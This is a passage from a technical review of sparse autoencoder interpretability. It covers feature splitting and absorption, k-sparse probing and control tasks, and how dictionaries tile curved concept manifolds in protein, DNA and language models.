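Only a poor reconstruction and a readable error together point to a failure, because the error can be readable even when the dictionary has captured the concept in one feature. Suppose a feature has exactly the right direction **d**, of length 1, and the concept is present with strength a. The feature's strength z minimises (a − z)² + λz, so z = a − λ/2. The penalty therefore leaves (λ/2)**d** in the error whenever the concept is present, and a probe on the error could read the concept perfectly.

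The kinase pattern is harder to interpret. A linear probe on the full activation reads along a single direction, so its high score shows that one direction is enough to read the concept. But the scores don't show whether the network uses that direction or whether it is merely the sum of several directions for separate kinase families. If a linear probe on the full activation did poorly and a nonlinear one did well, that would suggest joint coding or a curved manifold instead.

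### Comparisons on real models

Hinjos and Urcelay (2026), in *Generative Latent Priors for Interpreting and Steering Protein Language Models*, tested single units and small groups of features on 110 Swiss-Prot concepts. They took residues with and without each concept from the same proteins, so a unit couldn't score well just by recognising the protein. The best single feature in Simon and Zou's dictionaries had an average AUC of 0.845 for the smallest ESM-2 and 0.872 for the 650-million-parameter version. Single entries of the residual stream scored 0.833 and 0.872.

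SAE features are hardly better than neurons by this measure, whereas Simon and Zou found nearly ten times as many concepts with features as with neurons. Part of the difference may lie in the scores, because false positives lower F1 much more than AUC when a concept is rare. A detector that fires on 80% of a concept's residues and 10% of the others has an AUC of 0.85. If the concept covers 1% of residues, only about 7% of the residues the detector fires on belong to the concept, and its F1 is far below 0.5.

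Hinjos and Urcelay also trained a diffusion model to generate realistic ESM-2 activations and probed its internal units, which they call meta-neurons. The best single meta-neuron averaged 0.903 in the small network and 0.932 in the large one. It beat the best SAE feature on 104 and 105 concepts respectively, but a probe with up to 20 SAE features matched it on 94 and 101 of these. For most concepts, the SAE dictionary therefore contains the information but spreads it over several features, while the diffusion model holds it in one unit.

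A linear combination of SAE features accounts for about three quarters of the variance in a typical winning meta-neuron. This suggests that most of the information in it was already present in linear form, although the diffusion model might have computed some concepts itself, since meta-neurons are nonlinear.

For DNA, *LAMBDA*, a benchmark for detecting prophages with genomic language models, compares Evo 2's prophage feature, f/19746, with a neural network trained on Evo 2's representations. The feature scored 0.636 on average, close to the network's 0.680, measured by the Matthews correlation between predicted and true labels, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the feature's performance varies by genome. In some genomes it activates cleanly on prophages, while in others it activates across the whole genome or in the wrong places.

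The largest such comparison comes from language models. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, using 113 datasets that each posed a yes-or-no question about text. They compared SAE probes that used k = 16 or 128 features with five standard kinds of classifier trained on the full activation. The SAE probes outperformed the standard classifiers on only 2.2% of the datasets. They improved with larger k and with more features active per token, but dictionary size made little difference.

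Peng and colleagues attribute such results to the information an SAE loses when it reconstructs an activation. That is plausible, but a probe that uses only 128 features also misses the information in the other features. A probe trained on the whole reconstruction would show how much of the gap comes from each loss.

### Feature splitting

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied how SAEs divide up a concept, using the first letter of a word, a property with unambiguous labels. They prompted the language model Gemma-2-2B to name first letters, took its activations at the word itself, and compared linear probes with features from a public collection of SAEs. No SAE's features matched the linear probes.

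One reason was that some concepts had split into several features. In one dictionary, the letter L had one feature for words starting with a capital L and another for words starting with a lower-case l. A probe using both features had a clearly higher F1 than a probe using either one alone. For the letter N, a second feature added almost nothing. Chanin and colleagues count an extra feature as part of a split if F1 rises by more than 0.03 when the probe goes from k to k + 1 features. They chose this threshold after seeing F1 rise by 0.05 to 0.1 in clear cases.

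The test works best for splits into a few large pieces. Suppose n features with perfect precision divide a concept equally. A probe with k of them has a recall of k/n, so

$$F_1(k) = \frac{2k}{n+k}$$

When a concept needs two features, adding the second raises F1 from 0.67 to 1. When it needs fifty, each of the first few features adds just under 0.04, and the ninth adds only 0.029. Stopping there would give a count of eight features for a concept that needs fifty, at an F1 of 0.28. Protein families can be this numerous, so a researcher should look at the whole curve and the score where it levels off.

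### Feature absorption

The other reason was absorption. One dictionary had a feature for words that begin with S, with an F1 of 0.81. It fired on most such words but not on "short", which had its own feature. The "short" feature had a cosine of only 0.12 with the linear probe for S, about a fifth of the general feature's. But it fired about five times as strongly on "short" as the general feature did on other S words, so it contributed about as much of the S direction.

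Chanin and colleagues then tested whether the model used this contribution. Ablating the "short" feature had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the letter. When they first removed the part of the feature that lay along the probe direction, ablating the rest had no significant effect. The network still represented "starts with S" for this word, but the SAE had encoded it in another feature.

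This arrangement lowers the sparsity penalty. Suppose a general concept and a specific one have directions at right angles, and the specific concept never occurs without the general one. When both occur, using a separate feature of strength 1 for each gives a penalty of 2λ. A single feature along the diagonal reconstructs the same activation at strength 1.41, with a penalty of 1.41λ. In a simulation with four known features, an SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently. When one occurred only together with another, the SAE's feature for the more general one stopped firing whenever both were present. The reconstruction was no worse, and none of the features in the underlying data was spread out.

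To measure absorption, Chanin and colleagues first use the k-sparse probe to find the main features for a letter. They then look for words on which all of these are silent but the linear probe is correct. A word counts as absorbed if one other feature has a much larger ablation effect than the rest and points at least slightly in the probe's direction. The rate is

$$\text{absorption rate} = \frac{\text{number of absorbed words}}{\text{true positives of the linear probe}}$$

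Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, and the measured rate rose with larger dictionaries and stronger sparsity. They expect their measure to underestimate absorption, because it misses cases where several features absorb the concept together or where the main feature still fires weakly.

The k-sparse curve detects absorption poorly. If a general feature with perfect precision misses 10% of its concept and ten specific features each cover 1%, adding one of them raises F1 by about 0.005, far below the threshold for a split.

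Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, found similar gaps without using labelled concepts. They had a language model write new texts similar to those on which a feature fires, then checked whether the feature fired on them. Of 1,347 features that were easy to interpret, 82 fired on at most half of the new texts. In all seven types of SAE tested, average sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew.

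### A protein family that absorbs its domain

Absorption can occur when one concept implies another, which is common in biology. For example, every member of a kinase family has a kinase domain. *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology* (Adams, Bai et al., 2025) found that ESM-2 represents a protein with a combination of generic and family-specific features. An SAE could therefore learn a general kinase feature that stays silent on one family of tyrosine kinases, because the feature for that family already includes the general kinase direction. Someone who looked only at the general feature would conclude that ESM-2 doesn't represent this family as kinases.

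The first-letter method applies here with few changes. One trains a linear probe for "kinase domain" on the raw activations and collects the domains that the probe detects but the general kinase feature does not fire on. If these domains come from many families, the general feature may be unreliable. Absorption is more likely if they come mostly from one family and the same family-specific feature fires on all of them. One then removes the part of that family-specific feature that lies along the probe direction and checks whether the network's predictions for kinase residues get worse.

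The nested Matryoshka SAEs that Parsan and colleagues trained on ESM-2 should make it less common for a general kinase feature to stay inactive on a kinase family that has its own feature. If the smallest group contains the general feature but not the family feature, that group's reconstruction error increases when the general feature doesn't activate on the family.

### What a probe can compute for itself

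The main objection to all of these counts is that a probe may compute a concept that the network never uses. A linear probe on 2,560 numbers can usually fit any labels on 2,560 residues, even random ones. A k-sparse probe has far fewer weights to fit, which Gurnee and colleagues regard as an advantage, but choosing the best few of thousands of features restores some of the ability to fit arbitrary labels.

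A *control task* measures how well the probe can do without the concept. In the simplest version, one shuffles the labels among residues, repeats the whole procedure, including the choice of features, and scores the probe on proteins it hasn't seen. The AUC should be close to 0.5, and anything higher means information has leaked between the training and test data. For their control, Simon and Zou shuffled the network's weights instead of the labels.

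A stricter version is more informative for proteins. It assigns each protein family one random label, shared by all its members, and splits the proteins as before. If relatives fall on both sides of the split, the probe can do well by recognising families. The gap between its scores on the real and random labels is therefore a better measure than either score alone. For example, an AUC of 0.95 on the real labels would mean little if the probe reached 0.93 on the random ones.

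Shuffling the labels can't reveal whether a feature tracks the concept or something correlated with it. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that distinguished AI-written from human text with an AUC of 0.82, but it fired mainly on full stops and other punctuation. AI-written texts in that dataset ended in a full stop more often. Shuffling the labels would have lowered the score to 0.5, making the feature look like a genuine detector of AI-written text. A baseline using only the last character would have shown that final punctuation helped distinguish the two groups.

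The equivalent for proteins is to train the same classifier on the sequence, for example on which runs of three amino acids it contains. If this classifier predicts the concept as well as the one trained on SAE features, the SAE classifier's success is no evidence that the network has learned the concept. Hinjos and Urcelay avoided the most obvious cases by leaving out labels that only identify the amino acid.

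The baseline also needs the same advantages as the SAE probe. When Kantamneni and colleagues let SAE probes combine features across a whole text instead of using only the last token, the probes outperformed the baselines on 19.6% of datasets. This fell to 8.7% once the baselines could also combine tokens.

Both kinds of control can show only that the probe found the concept in the activations and that a simpler explanation is unlikely, not that the network uses the concept. Ablating the "short" feature gives stronger evidence of use because it changed the model's answer.

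### Predictions from protein features

Several protein studies use many SAE features to predict a biological property, but a classifier usually needs far fewer features than it is given. Adams and colleagues trained linear probes on ESM-2's SAE features to predict a protein's thermostability and its location in the cell, and recovered sequence patterns already known to affect both. An ordinary linear probe can give every feature a weight, so this method identifies useful features but doesn't show how few would be enough.

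Thermostability probably has several parts. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* reports that SAE features predict the melting temperature of nanobodies, a small type of antibody, just as well as the embeddings they came from do. The features linked to high melting temperatures include some for disulfide bonds and some for a group of four residues characteristic of nanobodies. These are different physical causes of stability, so one would expect more than one feature. But the study's model was first fine-tuned for thermostability, so the result is only weak evidence of how an ordinary protein model represents thermostability.

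*Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* describes each protein by the 64 features that are strongest on average across its residues. The classifier can use more than 64 features overall, because different proteins have different sets of 64. It has a weight for each of 16,384 features in each of 161 enzyme classes, or about 2.6 million weights for 3,894 training proteins, and a k-sparse curve can't be derived from these numbers.

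As a sequence baseline, the study trained the same type of classifier on runs of three amino acids. It reached 57.3%, against 78.9% with the SAE features, so the features contain more than short sequence patterns. Using how strongly each feature was active, as well as whether it was active, raised the figure to 85.6%, which is better than BLASTp. The comparison doesn't include a probe on ESMC's raw activations, which is needed to tell whether the SAE lost information about enzyme function or only rearranged it.

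A harder test left one enzyme class at a time out of training and measured how often its broader group, such as hydrolases, was predicted correctly. Accuracy was 47.7% with SAE features and 26.6% with the sequence baseline. The study compares these with 14.3% for random guessing among seven groups, but hydrolases make up 23% of the benchmark, so always answering "hydrolase" could also beat random guessing. The lead over the sequence baseline is better evidence, and it suggests that some features respond to chemistry shared between classes, especially in hydrolases (68.3% correct). Accuracy was only 22.6% for isomerases, which rearrange the atoms within a molecule.

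*Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2* predicts loss of function from the number of sequence positions where a concept feature weakens, not from the number of features that represent the concept. The study matched SAE features with labels such as "kinase domain" and "ATP binding site", then changed single amino acids in the protein and recorded the positions where a matched feature fell below its normal strength. The more positions a change affected, the more function the protein lost in laboratory tests. In five kinase experiments, the drops in feature strength were concentrated in subdomain IX, a region where damage is known to impair the enzyme.

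The SAEs were not trained on the laboratory measurements, so the result can't come from a probe fitted to those measurements. It could still reflect conservation, because changes at positions that evolution has kept constant tend to damage proteins and may also disturb many of ESM-2's features. A conservation score for each position would be a suitable baseline.

### Why weights can't simply be counted

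It may seem that one could train a classifier on all features and count those with a large weight. This fails when features are correlated. If two features always have the same strength z, the probe depends only on the sum of their weights:

$$w_1 z + w_2 z = (w_1 + w_2)\,z$$

When two features are exact copies, weights of 1 and 0 give the same predictions as 0.5 and 0.5, so the number of features counted depends on the penalty used to fit the weights. A penalty on squared weights is smallest when the weight is split evenly, so with ten copies each gets a tenth of the total and the concept appears to be spread over ten features. A penalty on absolute weights is the same for either split between exact copies, but with near copies it tends to keep the strongest and drop the others, which makes the concept look localised.

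A large probe weight doesn't show that a feature represents the concept. Suppose feature A fires on zinc fingers and iron–sulphur clusters, and feature B fires only on iron–sulphur clusters. The best probe for zinc fingers gives A a weight of 1 and B a weight of −1. B never fires on a zinc finger, but it gets a large weight because it cancels A's false positives.

The k-sparse curve avoids some of this by retraining the probe for each set, but it measures only the smallest sufficient set, so it can miss redundant copies. Gurnee and colleagues recommend removing the chosen units and searching again. Repeating this until the score falls to chance gives a second count, the number of units removed. If one feature identifies a concept with an AUC of 0.95, but the concept stays readable until fifteen features are removed, then it is stored in many features even though one is enough to read it.

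## How sparse autoencoders divide a curved concept

A k-sparse probe can need many features for a concept that the network stores compactly, because an SAE's features are straight directions and some concepts are curved. Coiled coils, for example, repeat every seven residues, and a protein model might represent a residue's place in the repeat as one of seven points on a circle, which would take up only two dimensions. The ESMC feature that fires on every seventh residue of coiled coils might then cover just one of those points, with other features covering the rest.

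### Why an autoencoder tiles a circle

Suppose a network represents the values of a concept as points on a circle. An SAE's feature strengths can't be negative, so two features at right angles can reconstruct only the quarter of the circle between them. Four evenly spaced features, one in each direction along the two axes, can reconstruct every point exactly.

More features can't improve on an exact reconstruction, but they can lower the sparsity penalty. A point that lies exactly on a feature's direction needs a total strength of 1. A point halfway between two neighbouring features needs both, and their total strength is

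$$\frac{1}{\cos(180^\circ/n)}$$

This is the highest L1 penalty on the circle. Training lowers the average penalty over all points, which is tan(π/n) / (π/n), with the angle in radians.

| Features on the circle | Highest L1 cost | Average L1 cost | Largest squared error with one active feature | Cosine between neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.41 | 1.27 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 8 | 1.08 | 1.05 | 0.15 | 0.71 |
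| 24 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 0.02 | 0.97 |

Going from four features to eight cuts the average penalty by 17%, and going from eight to 24 cuts it by another 5%. The SAE therefore gets a lower penalty by covering the circle with more features that each fire on a shorter arc, even though the circle has only two dimensions.

A TopK SAE has no L1 penalty, so how much it gains from tiling depends on how many features it can activate at once for the circle. If it can activate only one, it has to use the nearest direction, and more tiles reduce the error, as the fourth column shows. If it can activate two, four features are enough to reconstruct the circle perfectly, and further tiling brings no benefit.

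Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty on points from a circle. The loss fell slightly as they added features and levelled off only once there were dozens. With more than four features, the trained SAEs don't match the table exactly, because a one-layer encoder can only approximate the best strengths.

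### Competition for features

A dictionary has a limited size, so features that tile a circle aren't available for other concepts. Michaud and colleagues adapted a model of how neural networks improve with size to work out what this costs. Let pᵢ be the share of activations in which concept i is present, and Lᵢ(nᵢ) the average loss on that concept when nᵢ features serve it. The best dictionary of N features minimises

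$$\sum_i p_i\,L_i(n_i), \qquad \sum_i n_i = N$$

The model assumes that each feature helps represent only one concept and that different concepts lie in subspaces at right angles to each other. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that absorption and overlapping directions violate these assumptions.

If every concept is a single direction, its first feature brings the whole gain. The best dictionary then has one feature for each of the N most common concepts, and a dictionary twice as large finds twice as many. For curved concepts, the model uses two power laws:

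$$p_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)}, \qquad L_i(n_i) \propto n_i^{-\beta}$$

The exponent α describes how quickly concepts become rarer down the ranking, and β describes how quickly the loss on one concept falls as the concept gains features. When β is small, another feature always reduces the loss a little further.

In the best allocation, one more feature would bring the same gain wherever it went. Setting these gains equal gives

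$$n_i \propto p_i^{1/(1+\beta)} \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)/(1+\beta)}$$

If β is greater than α, the number of concepts found grows in proportion to N. If β is less than α, the most common concepts take a fixed share of the dictionary however large it gets, and the number of concepts found grows only as

$$D(N) \propto N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$$

If α = 0.5 and β = 0.25, the exponent is 1.25 / 1.5, or 0.83, so a dictionary 100 times wider finds only about 46 times as many concepts. With these values, the most common concept gets about 18% of all features in a very large dictionary.

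One curved concept can be enough to cause this. Michaud and colleagues simulated a case where the most common concept is a manifold and every other concept needs just one feature. With α = 0.5 and a much smaller β, an SAE with 100 million features found 3 million concepts, and the other 97 million features tiled the manifold. Setting the gain from one more tile equal to the gain from one more concept gives this split when β is about 0.05.

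In a protein model, a common property that varies continuously could in the same way use up features that would otherwise represent rare domains. A rare zinc-finger type might then have no matching feature because of this competition within the dictionary, even if the network represents that type well.

### Whether trained autoencoders do this

Michaud and colleagues do not know whether β is below α in real SAEs. On artificial manifolds, they found that β depended strongly on the shape. SAEs trained on hollow spheres of six to eight dimensions gave a β of roughly 0.05, and the higher-dimensional spheres could take at least 10,000 features without the loss levelling off.

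All points on a hollow sphere have the same length, but a real concept probably varies in intensity as well as in value. When Michaud and colleagues let the points' lengths vary between 0.5 and 2, tiling stopped early, and the loss levelled off at about two features per dimension, which would be four for a circle. They consider this the strongest argument that manifolds do not badly distort real dictionaries.

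A likely reason is that a ReLU feature needs a threshold to output zero for points outside its arc, and a fixed threshold gives a wider arc for long vectors than for short ones. Four features along the axes need no threshold, so they work at every length. This argument does not apply to TopK SAEs, which compare features with each other instead of with a fixed threshold. Michaud and colleagues ran the test with ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs (a JumpReLU feature passes on its full strength once it exceeds a learned threshold), while many SAEs for protein models use TopK.

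The value of α is also uncertain. Michaud and colleagues ranked the features of two public SAEs for Gemma-2-2B by how often they fire, and found that frequency fell with rank at slopes of −0.57 and −0.74. They suggest that α could therefore be 0.5 to 0.7. But in their formula the slope is −(1 + α), so these slopes would give a negative α, and β could not be below it. Tiling and absorption also change how often features fire, so the estimate could be too high or too low.

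If an SAE tiles a curve finely, neighbouring features should point in nearly the same direction. Few features in the Gemma-2-2B dictionaries had a neighbour that close. Some dictionaries had between 10 and 100 features with a cosine above 0.97 to their nearest neighbour, but in the one that Michaud and colleagues examined, those neighbours never fired. In an SAE for the image model InceptionV1, a larger share of features had near-parallel neighbours, although these could be duplicates. The Gemma dictionaries therefore show little sign of tiling as fine as 24 features on a circle. This test would miss coarser tiling, because eight features on a circle have a cosine of only 0.71 with their neighbours.

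### Capture, shattering and dilution

The allocation model counts how many features a manifold receives but says little about how they divide it. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, start from a more general description of activations, the *additive mixture of manifolds*:

$$\mathbf{x} = \sum_{i \in S} f_i(m_i)$$

S is the small set of concepts present in an input, mᵢ is a position on the manifold of concept i, and fᵢ maps that position into activation space. If every manifold is a straight ray, the mixture reduces to the usual picture in which each concept has one direction. Bhalla and colleagues use the mixture as a working assumption and do not claim that networks satisfy it exactly.

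The dimension of a manifold can mean either the number of coordinates needed to state a position on it or the number of dimensions, k, of the smallest flat space that contains it. One angle gives a position on a circle, but the circle lies in a plane, so k = 2. A helix also needs only one coordinate, but has k = 3. The surface of a doughnut needs two coordinates, and the version in the paper has k = 4.

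An SAE *captures* a manifold if a fixed group of at most k features reconstructs every point on it. Writing G for the group and ε for the permitted error, this means

$$\Big\|\mathbf{x}_m - \sum_{j \in G} z_j(\mathbf{x}_m)\,\mathbf{d}_j\Big\| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every point } \mathbf{x}_m \text{ on the manifold}$$

The features then act as coordinate axes. All of them are active across the whole manifold, and their relative strengths determine a point's position on it.

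Bhalla and colleagues prove a theorem that guarantees capture under three conditions. The dictionary must contain k features that span the manifold's flat space, the SAE must reconstruct the manifold with a small error, and the features must not be too similar. If μ is the largest cosine between any two features in the dictionary, ignoring its sign, the last condition is

$$\mu < \frac{1}{2k-1}$$

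The cosine between any two features must be below 1/3 for a circle and below 1/7 for the doughnut. If features are more alike than this, several equally small groups of features can describe the same activation, and the SAE may use different groups for different points.

The theorem assumes an ideal method for choosing the strengths and allows them to be negative. An ordinary SAE can't use negative strengths, so it needs at least three features instead of two to represent a circle around the origin. If it uses four features, one for each half-axis, opposite features have a cosine of −1, which breaks the condition on μ. The theorem therefore explains what favours capture but guarantees little about the SAEs that researchers train.

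When a manifold has more than k features, Bhalla and colleagues distinguish two forms of tiling. In *shattering*, each feature fires on its own patch and the patches hardly overlap, so moving along the manifold turns one feature off and the next one on. In *dilution*, several features fire at each point, and the set changes gradually from point to point. For a circle with 24 features, one or two would be active at a time under shattering. Under dilution, six might be active, most of them shared with neighbouring points, but no small group would be enough for the whole circle.

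A dictionary can also be made of points instead of directions, so that it reconstructs an activation as a weighted average of nearby landmarks. Such a dictionary can cover a single manifold well, but it can't separate two manifolds that are present together, because each landmark then represents a combination of positions. Two circles with 24 positions each have 576 combinations, whereas a dictionary with separate directions for each circle would need only 48 features.

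### A test on known manifolds

To see which regime occurs, Bhalla and colleagues generated activations from manifolds they had defined. They used six variants of each of eight types, including circles, spheres, helices and straight segments, and placed the resulting 48 manifolds at random in a 128-dimensional space. They made each sample by adding points from four of the manifolds, plus a little noise. They then trained TopK SAEs with 512 features on two million samples, varying the number of active features, K, from 3 to 25.

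They measured capture with *restricted R²*. For each manifold, one picks n features, reconstructs the manifold's contribution from these alone, and compares the result with the true contribution **m**:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum \|\mathbf{m} - \hat{\mathbf{m}}^{(n)}\|^2}{\sum \|\mathbf{m} - \bar{\mathbf{m}}\|^2}$$

Here **m̂**⁽ⁿ⁾ is the restricted reconstruction and **m̄** is the average contribution. A score near 1 at n = k means the SAE has captured the manifold. A circle split into 24 tiles scores only about 0.1 at n = 2, even if the full dictionary reconstructs it perfectly.

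Restricted R² was highest when K, the number of active features, was near 4, and fell at lower and higher values. With fewer active features, the SAE shattered manifolds across unrelated groups of features. With more, it showed dilution, in which many redundant features fired at each point and each became less specific.

Capture may have been incomplete even at the peak of K = 4. The manifolds have an average k of 2.6, so four of them together need about ten active features, but K = 4 allows only one per manifold. In the same experiment, the groups that emerge from the features' firing patterns were clearest at a K of about 8 to 16, which is closer to this estimate.

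The scores may also be too low for SAEs whose features can't have negative strengths. The procedure picks features by how much of the remaining variance their directions explain, regardless of sign. Once it has picked two half-axes of a circle, no variance remains in the plane for the opposite two to explain, so it doesn't add them. The score then stays at 0.5, even though the dictionary describes the circle with only four features.

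The test was easier than a real network in one respect. The 48 manifolds need 126 dimensions in total and the network has 128, so there are enough for all of them, although their random subspaces overlap somewhat. A small protein model would have too few dimensions for everything it represents.

### Curved concepts in Llama

Bhalla and colleagues then collected activations at layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta, for nine concepts that vary continuously or have an ordering, such as temperature, colour, the days of the week and the years. Most of the activations came from prompts with one changing part, such as "They are {age} years old." The days formed a circle, the years a helix and the colours a bowl, while most of the other concepts were closer to lines.

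Bhalla and colleagues also tested whether the model uses these arrangements. For five of the concepts, they divided the values into five to ten ranges and averaged the activations in each range. They then moved a prompt's activation step by step from one average to the next, and the model's predictions changed to match. In the temperature test, the probabilities of words from "freezing" to "burning" changed smoothly along the path. This is good evidence that position on the manifold affects the output. However, the edits used averages of raw activations, so they don't test Bhalla and colleagues' suggestion that changing a single SAE feature often works badly because it pushes the activation off the manifold.

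Bhalla and colleagues trained SAEs with five architectures (standard L1, JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka) on 500 million tokens, with 32,768 or 65,536 features. They analysed only the SAEs that explained more than 85% of the variance. Averaged over concepts and architectures, restricted R² kept rising until the number of features was well above the number of dimensions of each manifold, then levelled off. This does not look like compact capture, and they place current SAEs in the dilution regime.

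Some of the extra features may be unrelated to the curved concept. In the simulation, the researchers knew exactly what each manifold contributed, but an activation from Llama contains everything the model represents at that token. For instance, the prompts for days of the week also varied the time of day, so some of the variance that the extra features explain could come from the time.

The division is easier to see in the features' *tuning curves*, which plot strength against the value of the concept. Each of the leading features for years responded to a limited set of years, and their ranges overlapped. Most SAEs had features for the last digit, which fired once every ten years, and others for the decade. These differ from tiles that each cover one stretch of the timeline. "1987" would activate a feature for years ending in 7 and another for the 1980s. The concept therefore also has parts,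 and the network or the text itself may have created this division.

Temperature looks more like ordinary tiling. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a less technical account of the same research, describes a feature labelled "Cold weather and its effects" at one end of the manifold and one about extreme heat at the other. Each label is accurate for its feature, but neither shows that the model arranges temperatures in order.

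Tiles can still be useful for describing what a network does. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku determines when to break a line of text. The model represents the number of characters so far on a curved manifold, which families of sparse features divide into ranges of character counts. The researchers compare these features to place cells, brain cells that fire when an animal is in a particular location. In their full account on the Transformer Circuits Thread, they treat the features as approximate local coordinates on the manifold. On this view, a tiled manifold can validly be described as continuous or in pieces, but treating each piece as a separate concept would be a mistake.

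### Grouping features by when they fire

If a dictionary has divided a manifold among several features, grouping those features might recover the manifold. Simon and Zou grouped ESM-2 features by the similarity of their decoder directions, but this can miss parts of a curved concept. With four features spaced evenly around a circle, neighbours have a cosine similarity of 0 and opposites −1, although all four describe the same concept. With 24, each feature's direction is similar to its neighbours' but not to those a quarter of the way round.

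Bhalla and colleagues therefore looked at which features fire together. They fitted an *Ising model*, originally a physical model of magnets, in which sᵢ is +1 if feature i fires and −1 if it doesn't:

$$p(\mathbf{s}) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\,s_i s_j + \sum_i h_i s_i\Big)$$

The number hᵢ accounts for how often feature i fires overall. The coupling Jᵢⱼ is positive if features i and j fire together more often than the rest of the model explains, and negative if they fire together less often. Suppose features A and B each tend to fire with feature C but have no other connection. The coupling between A and B is zero because C explains their correlation, although the correlation alone would suggest that they belong together.

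Each regime should have its own pattern of couplings. Capture gives positive couplings, because the whole group fires across the manifold. Shattering gives mostly negative ones, because features with separate patches exclude each other. Dilution gives a mixture. Bhalla and colleagues summarise the pattern for a group G by its average sign:

$$\rho(G) = \frac{1}{\binom{|G|}{2}} \sum_{i<j \,\in\, G} \mathrm{sign}(J_{ij})$$

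With a threshold τ between 0 and 1, their working definitions are as follows.

| Regime | Size of the group | Average sign of couplings |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | About k | At least τ |
| Shattering | Much larger than k | At most −τ |
| Dilution | Much larger than k | Between −τ and τ |

The definitions do not specify the value of τ or how large "much larger" is, which matters for the circle. If neighbouring features have positive couplings and all other pairs have negative ones, a circle with 24 tiles has 24 positive pairs out of 276, so ρ = −0.83, which is clearly shattering. A circle with only the four half-axes has four positive pairs out of six, so ρ = 0.33. Even this compact description would not count as capture under a strict threshold, because opposite half-axes can never fire together.

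To compare ways of grouping features, Bhalla and colleagues took the top three features for each of three Llama concepts (colours, days and temperature) and calculated the similarity of every pair under five measures. Ising couplings and conditional co-activation (the probability that one feature fires given that another does) separated the three concepts most clearly. Decoder cosine similarity and the correlation of feature strengths did not separate them. This agrees with the result from the feature atlas for Evo 2, but the Llama test involved only nine features, which the researchers had already chosen using labels.

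The method uses no labels. It fits the couplings between the dictionary's features, splits the features into communities with strong positive or negative couplings, and checks whether the feature strengths in each community vary in only a few dimensions. In one BatchTopK SAE with 32,768 features, it recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias. It also found a group that Bhalla and colleagues had not been looking for, which tracks the degree of measurement error and imprecision in scientific text.

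This approach will probably work poorly for rare features. Two features that each fire on one token in a thousand would coincide by chance only once in a million tokens, so it takes many millions of tokens to tell whether they exclude each other or are just rare. Features for small protein subfamilies could easily be this rare. Conditional co-activation also can't show whether two tiles that never overlap belong to the same manifold, because it is zero either way.

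Bhalla and colleagues call grouping features after training a workaround, because features that respond to several things make the firing patterns less clear. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (Jerpelea and Ananthram, 2026), which comes from outside Goodfire, supports this caution. It reports trying feature correlations and Ising-style couplings on SAEs for vision models without much success.

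Another experiment measured the effect of grouping on 128 artificial concepts, half of them straight and half curved. The score is the R² between a concept's true contribution and its reconstruction from the best-matching feature or group. The block-sparse dictionary in the last row learns its groups during training.

| Method | Concepts occur independently | Concepts tend to occur together |
|---|---|---|
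| Single SAE features | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| SAE features grouped by ValuePCA | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| SAE features grouped by partial correlation | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Block-sparse dictionary | 0.77 | 0.77 |

Grouping helped a lot when concepts occurred independently, but less when they tended to occur together, because the methods could merge different concepts into one group. Partial correlation, which, like the Ising model, removes indirect connections, lost less than ValuePCA did. Biological concepts often occur together, as certain domains regularly appear in the same proteins, so the right-hand column is probably the better guide for protein models.

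### Dictionaries made of blocks

A *block-sparse* dictionary uses small blocks of directions instead of single directions, so it needs no later grouping. Only a few blocks are active at once, but the strengths within an active block can vary freely and, in this design, can be negative. One block of two directions can therefore represent the whole circle. An active block indicates that the concept is present, and its strengths give the position on the circle.

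In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) tested three versions on known manifolds. The best-matching block explained between 93% and 97% of a manifold's contribution on average, while the best-matching feature of a TopK SAE explained about 53%. The gap is partly due to the choice of comparison, since a single direction could never match a block on a curved manifold. The comparison still shows that the same activations can look fragmented or whole, depending on whether the dictionary uses single directions or blocks.

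Fel and colleagues' best example from a real network is curve detection in InceptionV1. The network has neurons that detect curves at different orientations, and an earlier SAE had found features for orientations between those. Both the neurons and the SAE features divide the full range of orientations into pieces. Fel and colleagues trained a block-sparse dictionary on the same network and found one block that stayed active at every orientation and represented the orientation as a position on a closed loop.

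They conclude that the large number of SAE features is an artefact of the SAE rather than a property of the network. The evidence is convincing for the SAE features. But InceptionV1's own neurons also divide up the orientations, and these neurons provide the input to later layers. The network can therefore have one continuous manifold in its activation space and still compute it with many separate units, so it can correctly be described as one concept or as many neurons.

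Block-sparse dictionaries can still split a manifold across blocks. When Jerpelea and Ananthram trained ten that differed only in their random seed, some manifolds ended up in one block in some dictionaries and in two in others. The two blocks usually covered different dimensions of the manifold rather than different stretches of it. Changing the number of blocks didn't solve the problem, even when there were exactly as many blocks as concepts. When a new rule made overlapping blocks compete, the share of manifolds that a block recovered well rose from 77% to 90%.

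Labels can help keep a concept in one block. *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* (Chang and Krutsylo, 2026) used marked objects in photographs to guide the training of a block-sparse dictionary for the vision model DINOv3. For object categories left out of the guidance, the best single block detected 66.1% of the image crops containing the object, compared with 59.2% for a dictionary trained with the same labels but a simpler method. Both had false positive rates of about 5%.

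Swiss-Prot's residue labels could guide a protein dictionary in the same way. If a kinase domain then fitted into one block, this would show that the network's activations contain a compact description of it. It would be weaker evidence that the network itself processes the domain as one unit, because the labels would have influenced which description the dictionary learned.

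## The shape of biological concepts in activation space

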